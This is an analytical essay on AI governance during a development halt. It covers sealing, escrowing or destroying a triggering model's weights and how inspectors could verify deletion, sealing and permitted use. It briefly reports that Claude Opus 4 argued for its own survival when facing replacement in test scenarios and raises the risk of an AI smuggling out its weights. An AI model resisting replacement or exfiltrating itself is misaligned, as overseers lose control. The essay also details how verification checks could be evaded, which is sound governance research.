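The bank has had very little practice making these decisions. Nobody had requested any uranium since it opened in 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. It also took nine years to set up. The IAEA decided to create it in December 2010 (Dalton 2017, *IAEA Opens LEU Storage Facility For Kazakhstan Fuel Bank*), and the last deliveries arrived in December 2019 (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*). A custodian that took that long to set up would be no use in a six-month halt.

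### Objections to a custodian

The most serious objection is that the developer might keep a hidden copy, and proving that it hasn't is a separate problem. The developer would also have to deposit earlier checkpoints. Escrow would still help somewhat if a copy remained, because staff could no longer use the model openly. A secret project would have to involve few people and few chips, so it would speed up research much less.

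A custodian may also attract thieves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. But the developer's servers are already a target, and an encrypted file that nobody is running is easier to protect. Suppose each of five holders has a 2% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three lose theirs is about 1 in 13,000. If all five use the same faulty storage device, that chance could be close to 2%. Hosted access, like sales to customers, gives up much of this protection.

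Trade secrets are a smaller problem for sealed storage than for hosted access, because an encrypted file reveals little beyond its size. For hosted access, the developer must also supply working software, which would show the custodian's engineers a good deal about how the model is built. A foreign custodian may also face legal obstacles. The US government's June order against Anthropic covered even the company's own foreign employees, and an international body would have many foreign staff. In October it was still unclear whether the Trump administration's unpublished framework for AI models would prevent companies from sharing them with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

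Concentration of power is a stronger objection to hosted access than to sealed storage. If a custodian operates the only working copy of the world's most capable model, the custodian's managers and host country will be tempted to use it themselves. Splitting the key doesn't help while the model is running. Separate organisations could run the machines, approve the projects and keep the logs, and any of them could be allowed to switch the model off. This would make the custodian slow, which is tolerable for research but not for an urgent security problem.

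No existing body has a mandate to do any of this. The technical body in the draft treaty could receive checkpoints for testing, but it would need new rules to act as a long-term custodian. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules, and governments could also give it custody of the weights. In the meantime, a developer and a few governments could use ordinary software to encrypt a model and split the key in days. Such sealed storage is the realistic option for a halt in the near future, and hosted access could follow once the parties have a building and staff they all trust.

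## Should the weights be destroyed?

Sealed storage and escrow both leave a copy of the weights that somebody has to guard for as long as it exists. If the weights are destroyed and no copy survives, nobody has to guard them, and nobody can steal the model, misuse it or quietly put it back into service once the public has lost interest. Proving that no copy survives is a separate problem, so we assume for now that the deletion is complete.

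A developer that destroys the weights still has the training data, the code, the records of the run and the staff who know how to repeat it. It may also have earlier checkpoints, saved outputs and smaller models trained on those outputs. It could therefore recreate the model, which would be expensive, though the cost falls every year.

### What it would cost to build the model again

Suppose the invented developer had spent $500 million on its training run when it stopped. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, so $500 million is plausible for a newer model. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, an equally capable model costs, after t years,

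500 / gᵗ million dollars

| Time since destruction | Cost if efficiency triples each year | Cost if it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $289 million | $204 million |
| 1 year | $167 million | $83 million |
| 2 years | $56 million | $14 million |
| 3 years | $19 million | $2 million |

The table holds chip prices constant. It also leaves out the experiments the developer ran to learn how to train the model, which it would not have to repeat. Time matters to the developer as much as money. Its run had lasted about 17 weeks, and with a threefold gain in efficiency the same chips could do the work in under six. After a one-year halt, a developer could have an equivalent model within two months, if the rules then allowed it.

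A criminal group might be able to run stolen weights, but it could not spend $167 million to train a frontier model. Destroying the weights protects best against groups like this. It delays a rival state with large computing clusters by a year or two at most.

Earlier checkpoints matter more than any of this, and an order to destroy only the final version would achieve very little. The run cost roughly $29 million a week, so if the checkpoint from the week before survives, the developer can recreate the triggering model for $29 million as soon as training resumes. Deleting all the checkpoints from the last eight weeks would raise the immediate cost to about $230 million. If no checkpoint survived, the cost would take more than two and a half years to fall to $29 million, assuming efficiency tripled every year.

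### Orders to delete models trained on misused data

American regulators already make companies delete models, though for a different reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires it when a company has trained a model on data it obtained or kept unlawfully. Officials call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for making wrongdoers give up what they gained.

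The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected personal information from Facebook users while telling them that it did not collect anything identifiable. The company trained algorithms on the data to target political and commercial advertisements. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part". Similar orders followed:

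- Everalbum (2021) had trained face recognition on its customers' photos and misled them about it. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.
- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022), had gathered children's data through a weight-loss app without following the rules on consent.
- Ring (2023) had mishandled customers' home video recordings. It had to delete the resulting models unless this was technically infeasible.
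- Rite Aid (2024) had used a biased face recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals.

The FTC doesn't always order companies to destroy their models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings to train Alexa, but let the company keep its existing models and only barred it from using deleted recordings to build or improve models in future.

The models in these cases were probably specialised tools, but the *New York Times* has asked in its lawsuit against OpenAI for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its articles. Andrews reports in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* that the 2025 proposal to settle a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic included $1.5 billion for the authors and the deletion of pirated books, but not of Claude.

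Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the FTC's formula could become grossly disproportionate when courts apply it to large models. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, because any unlawful data would require destroying the whole model. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, the rule would require destroying GPT-4, although nearly all of its value came from other data. True disgorgement would take only the profit from the wrongdoing. The rule would also let somebody with a tiny claim threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a large settlement.

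Wilf-Townsend would keep deletion as a remedy but limit its use. If most of the model's value came from the unlawful data, a court would usually order deletion. Otherwise the court would consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law, whether the harm from keeping the model outweighed the loss from deleting it, and how deletion would affect the public. It would also consider whether a milder remedy would work, such as filtering the outputs, training the model further or charging a licence fee. He compares this to cases in which somebody builds over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often let the building stand and award the neighbour money if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know they were crossing the boundary.

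### How a safety order would differ

In the data cases, the decision to destroy a model depends largely on where the model came from. But a model that triggers a halt may have been trained entirely on lawful data, and a developer that stopped training as promised has done nothing wrong. In that case there is no wrongful gain to take away, and officials would have to consider how much harm the weights could do, how likely they are to reach people who would misuse them, and whether anything short of destruction would prevent that harm.

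The later steps of Wilf-Townsend's test apply fairly well to the question of whether to destroy the weights. Sealed storage is the obvious milder remedy. Removing the dangerous skill is another, but he reports that current methods leave some of the information behind and can make the model worse at other things. One difference is that a court can often put a price on misused data afterwards. Nobody could compensate the victims of a biological attack in the same way, so officials would have to act on a risk, with much less evidence than a court would like.

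A safety order would also need different terms. A company that loses a model to the FTC may train another on lawful data, even one that is just as good. A safety order that allowed this would be pointless, so it would also have to limit training. It would have to cover earlier checkpoints and any distilled models that had acquired the dangerous ability. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would be more useful here than in the data cases, but it would need a limit too, because if staff had used the model for months, much of the company's ordinary software would come from it "in part".

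The FTC's powers are a poor basis for ordering a developer to destroy a model's weights for safety reasons. According to Wilf-Townsend, no statute or regulation dealt specifically with model deletion in 2025, and the agency had relied on its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices. Building a dangerous model is not unfair or deceptive in the ordinary sense, so a safety order would probably need a new law, such as the one Sanders and Casar have proposed.

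### What would be lost

The weights are evidence that saved records can only partly replace. OpenAI can still unseal the prototype that broke into Hugging Face and test an explanation that nobody had thought of in August. Investigators could also return to a model years later with better tools for reading its activations.

Keeping the weights also lets researchers compare old models with newer ones. When METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, one doubt was whether the scores of earlier models were too low. Researchers can check that by rerunning the same tests on those models, as long as the weights still exist. A third reason to keep the weights is to do safety research on the model.

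The fourth reason is that the model might have interests. If an AI system has experiences or preferences that matter morally, deleting it could wrong it. Nobody knows whether any current model does. It is also unclear how much better sealed storage would be for the model, since a sealed model isn't running either, although people could run it again. This reason seems too uncertain to outweigh a serious risk of mass deaths, but it could reasonably decide the matter in favor of keeping the weights when storage is cheap and secure.

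### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Anthropic has made a public promise that conflicts with destroying the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model deployed for "significant internal use" from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does. Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) describes the first full retirement under this policy, in January 2026. Anthropic repeated the commitment in August, in *Model deprecations*.

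Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and the models' own welfare may matter, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes behaved badly when ethical arguments weren't an option. Anthropic thinks models may behave better if retirement is less alarming to them.

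The commitment doesn't cover every triggering model. If a developer with this policy stopped a run early and only its testers had used the model, the commitment probably wouldn't cover the weights. It would cover them if staff had used the model widely for months. Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or mention intermediate checkpoints.

Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights doesn't require it to run the models, so sealed storage is compatible with it. Escrow probably is too, since the weights would still exist. Destroying the weights would break the commitment, which has no exception for dangerous models. A valid government order would override it, because a company can't use its own policy as a defence against the law. The case is harder if no law applies and Anthropic itself concludes that keeping the weights is too risky.

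In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic has released a model and people later discover that it is extremely dangerous in biology, hacking or self-improvement. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. Haggstrom thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have committed to preserving weights. He takes the possible welfare of models seriously, but he rejects preserving weights to keep models from misbehaving, because he thinks a company that has to placate a model should never have built it.

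His case for destruction depends on how secure the storage is. Suppose a theft would cause $50 billion of damage. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the expected harm from keeping the weights is $500 million a year, as much as the whole training run cost. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected harm is $5 million a year, and the research might well be worth that. No one has a reliable estimate of either the damage or the chance of theft, particularly for a model whose worst abilities are still unknown.

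Anthropic could promise to preserve model weights except in cases of extreme danger. This exception would weaken the reassurance for the models most likely to need it. But the company would probably break an unconditional promise in an emergency anyway, and it would be better to admit that in advance.

As a compromise, a reader of Haggstrom's post suggested keeping the dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility, letting safety researchers study it, and setting a date for permanent deletion. Governments have tried something very similar with the smallpox virus.

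### The last stocks of smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but laboratories still held samples of the variola virus that causes it. There had been 75 of these laboratories in 1975. By 1984 there were two, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. Getting rid of the last two proved much harder than reducing the number of sites.

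In 1994 a ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously that the risk of biological warfare or an accident outweighed the value of research on the smallpox virus, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. Two years later, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, chose 30 June 1999 as the date for destruction. Before then, the Assembly let the two laboratories keep their stocks until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission again, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003).

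In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but put off choosing a date for another three years. MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again* (2011) reports that Iran led the opposition to a plan, backed by the United States and Russia, to set a date for destruction in 2016. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for further research and plans to review this decision by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO's *Smallpox* still describes the retention as temporary.

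Supporters of destroying the smallpox virus make several arguments besides the risk of an accident. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that scientists had largely completed the approved research by 2011, and that other states could use the American and Russian stocks as an excuse for their own weapons. Supporters also argue that if those stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. Thailand has long favoured destruction. In 2024 its representative said that the countries that want to keep the virus should pay to make vaccines and treatments affordable for poorer ones, according to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024).

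On the other side, Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argues that scientists could still learn a great deal about the immune system from the virus and that nobody could undo its destruction. He also calls the benefit of destroying it "an illusion of safety", because scientists can now create a similar virus in a laboratory. Researchers strengthened that point in 2018 by publishing how they had built the related horsepox virus from scratch. However, this also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, since scientists who badly needed the virus could make it again.

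The delays allowed research that led to tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, which American regulators approved in 2018. WHO's advisers believe the research also helps against mpox, a related disease that still kills people. But the reasons for keeping the virus tend to change. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of the advisory committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine work beyond the studies already approved, and members disagreed about its use in diagnostic tests. Most still wanted it for work on antiviral drugs, including a second one that works differently from tecovirimat. Researchers studying a dangerous AI model could also find another useful experiment to run every year.

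Every two years, WHO inspects the two laboratories that hold the smallpox virus. Its spring 2026 inspection of the American one found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genetic code. Even so, in 2014 people found 16 old vials in another American facility, and six of them contained live virus. WHO staff and other witnesses watched the vials being destroyed. The vials had gone unnoticed for decades, and a forgotten backup of a model's weights certainly could too.

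### Where weights differ

Destroying a frontier model's weights should achieve more than destroying the variola virus would, at least for the first year or two. A laboratory can make the virus from public information using common procedures, whereas rebuilding the model takes a large cluster and, at first, hundreds of millions of dollars.

The virus also has almost no commercial value, while a developer with a sealed model has investors who would like it to earn money. This makes long-term storage by the developer riskier than storage by a public health agency, which is a reason to prefer an outside custodian.

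Smallpox becomes more dangerous as fewer people have immunity, but a model usually becomes less exceptional as other models catch up, so there is less to gain from stealing it and perhaps less to learn from studying it. During a strict worldwide halt, however, no other model catches up, and the triggering model may remain the most capable in the world until the halt ends.

Judging by the smallpox dispute, the first step should probably be to reduce the number of copies. A developer could delete its spare copies and nearby checkpoints within days and keep one or two sealed copies of the triggering model. This would sacrifice very little research and leave fewer copies to guard.

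Smallpox stocks survived each deadline for their destruction because governments could always agree to wait, which left the virus in storage. An agreement on weights could instead require deletion on a fixed date unless an independent body voted to keep the model for a named research project. Something valuable might be lost if that body deadlocked, but the developer could rebuild the model later if governments allowed it.

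Immediate destruction is harder to justify, because even a few weeks of contained study could reveal why the model was dangerous. The case for it is strongest when the model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and its developer can neither keep out capable thieves nor transfer the weights to another custodian. Testers have already established what such a model can do, so the weights would be much more useful to a thief than to a researcher.

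## How could outsiders verify that weights were deleted or sealed?

Inspectors can confirm that a particular copy of the weights is gone, and some of the methods are quite crude. They can't confirm in the same way that nobody has another copy, because it could be on any drive in the world. Barnett, who would not rely on deletion in a treaty, thinks nobody could verify it, but that is too pessimistic about individual copies.

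A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive small enough to carry out of the building in a pocket.

### Filling a drive with random data

Suppose a developer invites inspectors to watch it delete the model that triggered the halt. An engineer types a command and the file disappears from the screen. This proves very little, because deleting a file usually marks its space as free without erasing the data, and the developer controls the software that lists the files.

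*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced a test that doesn't depend on trusting that software. It works because a device can hold only so much data:

1. The inspectors establish how much the device can store, say one terabyte.
2. They send it one terabyte of random data, which it has to write over everything it holds.
3. They ask for the data back.
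4. They compare the reply with what they sent.

Inspectors can fill the device's memory with random data and then ask for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so if the device secretly kept 10 gigabytes of weights, it had no room for 10 gigabytes of the inspectors' data and can't return them. The inspectors never see the weights, so the developer's secrets are safe.

Inspectors can save time by asking for random samples of the data. If a device has discarded 1% of it, 500 requests have a more than 99% chance of exposing this. For a 99% chance of finding a one-terabyte model hidden among 100 petabytes (100,000 terabytes), inspectors would need about 460,000 requests, which is still feasible because each request can be tiny.

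Perito and Tsudik designed their proof for cheap sensors and controllers, and it relies on assumptions that suit such devices. The inspectors must know the device's capacity, its hardware must be unmodified, and it must get no outside help during the test. The device also needs a little read-only memory for the code that receives and returns the data.

A server in a data centre can easily break these assumptions. One with an undeclared second drive can pass the test with the weights untouched. A server could also send the inspectors' data to another machine and fetch it back on request. Inspectors can prevent this transfer by disconnecting the server. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proposes timing the replies instead, because a reply from a distant machine would arrive too late.

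A helper machine is harder to detect with a timing check when it is in the next rack. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own working memory in 70 to 200 billionths of a second and another server's in one to two millionths. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that inspectors could tell the two apart over a network. Inspectors would therefore have to wipe every connected machine at the same time. Otherwise, the developer could move the weights between machines ahead of them.

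The test also covers only one moment. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as the inspectors' data filling all the writable memory at some point during the test. Somebody could load the weights again an hour later from a copy elsewhere.

### How long a wipe takes

Sending one terabyte over a 10-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes. Filling 100 petabytes over a thousand such links takes about 22 hours. These are minimum times, because drives often can't write that fast. *Memory Wipes*, by the blogger samdorey, describes tests by Amodo Design in which a one-terabyte drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about 95 minutes to fill.

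Inspectors can avoid sending so much data if the device generates it. In *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions*, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011) used functions that have a short description but need a lot of memory to compute. In Bursuc and colleagues' second protocol, the inspectors also send only a short random seed. The device uses the seed to compute a long series of numbers, each depending on earlier ones, and stores some of them. The inspectors then require the device to return stored numbers faster than it could recompute them.

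This uses less bandwidth but more computation. In some of Amodo's tests, the device had to compute about 2,000 times as many numbers as it stored. The team estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, and that wiping the tray's 15 terabytes of disks as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours. It scaled these figures up from tests on H200 hardware and a single drive. It also tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, where it overwrote an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory.

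Amodo's engineers want to clear working clusters quickly so that nobody can hide forbidden computations in them. Deleting a model is less demanding because working memory loses its contents without power, so inspectors can shut the machines down and concentrate on the disks. They should cut the power as soon as the test ends, because the wiping software needs some unwiped memory to run. samdorey hopes to keep this below one gigabyte per system, but across 1,000 machines that could still be enough to hold a one-terabyte model.

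Flash drives create another gap, because they contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach. If 7% of the storage is spare, 100 petabytes of drives have room for 7,000 hidden copies of the model. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls reading every physical block the most reliable check, but doesn't recommend it because it is too slow and expensive. A company that just wants to comply is unlikely to hide anything in the spare storage, but a government with its own hardware laboratory might.

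### Destroying the key or the drive

If the developer stored the weights only in encrypted form, it can destroy the key instead of the weights. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing AI systems' memories, gives each item its own key and deletes the item by destroying that key. Destroying a key takes almost no time, however large the file.

If the weights are encrypted and the key is destroyed, outsiders must check for hidden copies of the key, which is short enough to write on a postcard, instead of copies of a large file. Key destruction is convincing only if the key never left a device that the inspectors trust, or if several parties held shares of it and enough of them destroyed theirs. It also doesn't remove unencrypted copies of the weights, and any machine that ran the model in the ordinary way once had such a copy in its memory.

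Shredding the drives is more convincing because it destroys the spare storage too, and inspectors don't have to trust any software. They record the serial numbers, watch the drives go into the shredder and examine what comes out. But shredding every drive in a data centre would be expensive. A 100-petabyte data centre might contain about 6,700 drives of 15 terabytes each, and the developer would also lose everything else on them. Shredding therefore makes more sense for a handful of drives that held the weights than for a whole data centre.

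Inspectors can't tell what was on a drive once it has been shredded or overwritten with random data, so a developer could have them destroy last year's model instead. They need to identify the file first by its hash, a short fingerprint that annawang's waiting-period proposal also relies on. The testers who find that the model has crossed the limit should record the hash of the weights they tested. Before the wipe, the inspectors check that the file on the drive has the same hash.

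Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require developers to file hashes of all checkpoints with at least one independent body. This would give inspectors a list of the earlier versions that must be deleted. However, inspectors can't find hidden copies by searching for files with the same hash, because changing a single weight changes the hash completely without making the model less useful.

### Checking a sealed copy

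A sealed model needs repeated checks because someone could unseal it at any time. The developer could encrypt the weights, publish a hash of the encrypted file and lock the drive in a box. Inspectors would then close the box with numbered seals that break or show marks if anyone opens it, and return at irregular intervals to examine the seals and recompute the hash.

A matching hash proves that the file is still there and unaltered, but not that nobody has copied it. At the read speeds that samdorey gives for recent drives, a thief could copy one terabyte in under two minutes if the destination could receive data that fast. Only the seals, cameras and guards provide evidence about what happened between visits.

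An intact seal is good evidence that a careless employee hasn't tampered with the hardware, but weaker evidence that a state hasn't, because a state can practise on identical seals in secret. Cankaya treats seals as one layer of defence and doubts that they or similar devices will soon expose all tampering by a highly capable opponent when the hardware is unguarded. The paper therefore relies on cameras, sensors or guards to watch the hardware.

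OpenAI could let outsiders make some of these checks on the prototype it sealed after the Hugging Face intrusion. METR could keep a hash of the encrypted file and visit the storage site every few months to check the file against it. METR could then confirm that OpenAI still had the file it had described, but not that there were no other copies.

### Looking for undeclared copies

By the time a model triggers a halt, copies of its weights may be on training servers, in backups, on the machines that run the model for staff, and with outside testers. An inspection would begin with the developer listing every drive and backup. The inspectors would then compare the list with purchase records and the hardware in the racks.

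Even an honest developer's records will contain discrepancies. If 1% of 6,700 drives fail each year, engineers will remove 67 drives a year, and someone will forget to record one. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate discrepancies, because the agreement would soon collapse if every error counted as cheating and would deter nobody if every error were excused.

Access logs record who opened the weights, and transfer logs record what left the building. A developer could edit its own logs, but outsiders could detect the edits if the developer had already given them a hash of each day's entries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the traffic entering and leaving an AI cluster for later checks. In Cankaya's similar design, only hashes leave the data centre. Inspectors later choose random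 samples, and the developer has to produce the data that match the hashes.

Such logs are useful only if they start early enough. At 400 gigabits a second, which samdorey gives as the speed of a regular data-centre link, copying out one terabyte takes 20 seconds. If inspectors install their equipment a week after the trigger, they can't tell whether anyone copied the weights during that week or the four months of training before it. Network logs also don't record weights carried out on a physical drive.

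Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre from the start, mainly so that inspectors can monitor every running copy. This would also make deletion easier to verify, since inspectors would have fewer places to search, but it would require an agreement before training began.

Governments can't track storage as they might track AI chips. Scher and colleagues' approach to tracking chips relies on the small number of companies that make advanced ones, but ordinary drives are on sale everywhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, based on chips, network equipment, sensors and people. The layers are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for months. A stored copy of the weights uses no chips, so the technical layers could at best detect someone running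 it at large scale.

### Asking the people who would know

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. For example, if each person who knows about a hidden copy has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 78% when 50 people know, 26% when ten know and 9% when three know. One person can hide a drive, whereas a secret training project would probably need dozens of people.

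Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect whistleblowers and interviews to work for a wide range of agreements. That may be right for training and research, which involve many people over a long time. Baker and colleagues' caution seems more appropriate for a stored copy, at least until the developer tries to use it and has to tell more people.

Money could make people more willing to report. Scher cites the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, if hiding a model carried a $1 billion fine, an informant could receive $100 million to $300 million. Scher also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families in case they have to flee their country.

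Inspectors could also separately interview the engineers who managed storage and backups, and look for contradictions. Scher suggests that an interviewee's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Polygraphs would add little, since scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

These methods don't have to find every copy to discourage cheating. Cankaya cites a rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a hidden copy were worth $500 million to the developer and exposure would cost it $2 billion, a detection chance above 25% would be enough. In the example above, the chance reaches that level when ten people share the secret. The same chance would be much less likely to deter a government that thinks the model could decide a war, because its expected gain would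 be far larger.

A last option is inspection at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state, and that state can't refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team arrives at its border. That is plenty of time to move a drive holding the weights, though it may be short for a chemical plant. Inspectors would be more likely to find servers running the model, or records that mention it. No member has ever used this right, as Scher notes, so it is untested against a determined cheat.

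### Syria's incomplete declaration

The convention's routine inspections have a much longer record. Members declare their stocks, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the quantities and verify the destruction. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. An American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes aboard a ship, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that the destruction was complete.

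Those chemicals are almost certainly gone. The dispute was about what Syria had left off the list. An OPCW team began examining the declaration in 2014, and Syria amended it repeatedly as inspectors raised questions. Samples contained traces of nerve agents or their ingredients that the declaration didn't explain. In April 2017, more than a year after the announcement, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, which the government denied. When President Assad fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still open. The new authorities have promised to help inspectors find what remains.

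A country can carefully destroy everything on its declared list even if the list is incomplete. Inspectors of AI models would have more trouble finding omissions than the OPCW did, because chemical agents leave traces that a laboratory can detect years later. Making the agents also uses up ingredients, so inspectors can compare a country's imports with the amount of agent it declares. Copying model weights uses up no ingredients, and a drive that held them leaves no trace in the room after somebody removes it.

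In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical weapons with no inspectors present, and afterwards it could never fully prove what it had done. A developer that deleted its triggering model right after the failed test would have the same difficulty, even if it acted in good faith. It should seal the weights, record their hash and wait for the inspectors.

### Which claims inspectors could check now

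| Developer's claim | Best available check | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| "We destroyed this copy" | Match the hash, then watch the drive being shredded | Yes |
| "These servers no longer hold the weights" | Inspect the hardware, disconnect the servers and run a proof of secure erasure | Probably for a few servers; nobody has shown it for a large data centre |
| "The sealed file is the model that triggered the halt" | Compare its hash with the one the testers recorded | Yes, if they recorded it |
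| "Nobody has opened the sealed copy" | Seals, cameras, guards and irregular visits | Reasonably well against a company, less so against a state |
| "No copy left the data centre" | Traffic logs from before training began, and searches of people leaving | Not with much confidence |
| "No other copy exists" | Inventories, interviews, whistleblowers and surprise inspections | No, though they may uncover a lie |

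A certificate of deletion should list the copies that inspectors saw destroyed, the places where they looked for others and anything they weren't allowed to examine. Governments that need more assurance will have to watch for someone running the model, because a hidden copy can do no harm until someone runs it.

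## How could outsiders verify that a model is used only for permitted purposes?

Suppose the agreement lets the invented developer's staff use the triggering model for safety research and fixing security flaws, but not for capabilities research. Inspectors would have to find out whether the chips are on, whether they are training or running a model, which model they are running, and what the work is for. Each of these is harder to determine than the last. Inspectors can use a power meter to check whether a chip is on, but they have no instrument that measures what someone intends to do with a model's answer.

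### Are the chips on?

Inspectors can verify a shutdown by disconnecting the chips' power cables and guarding them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses this as a fallback when other checks don't give enough assurance, and would have inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already have security cameras, and suggest checking each building's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

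Shutting down the developer's chips is a check that is ready to use, but it is expensive because the same chips also run older models for customers, so Barnett treats it as a last resort. If the developer keeps the model that triggered the halt on a separate cluster, inspectors can shut down only that cluster, but they then need a way to confirm that the model isn't running on the others.

### Are they training a model or running one?

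When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this pattern. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, using five minutes of readings at a time. It raised false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large training run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

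A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an honest operator would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence over a whole day produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they did not check their own model of inference against real power readings. They also warn that some inference is regular enough to resemble training. One example is running a model through a large batch of test questions, which safety researchers would often do with a frozen model.

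Inspectors can learn more by measuring closer to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the weights, which a freeze forbids. They tested only one chip. Inspectors using this method would need physical access and probably a permanent presence on site.

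Inspectors could get evidence more easily from the chips' built-in sensors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip, without access to the weights or the data. They used nine readings taken once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. But the operator's software reports these readings, so inspectors can rely on them only if the hardware protects them from tampering.

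The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs are training, it would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 300. A flag therefore justifies a closer look but not an accusation. Jia adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

Another approach, which the draft treaty would allow, is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips so that large-scale training becomes impractical. Groups that train one model together normally have to share their results after every step, which means about two terabytes for a model with a trillion two-byte parameters. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, each exchange would take nearly four and a half hours, and 10,000 steps would take about five years. The same link could carry about 30 million tokens of text a second, which is plenty for serving customers.

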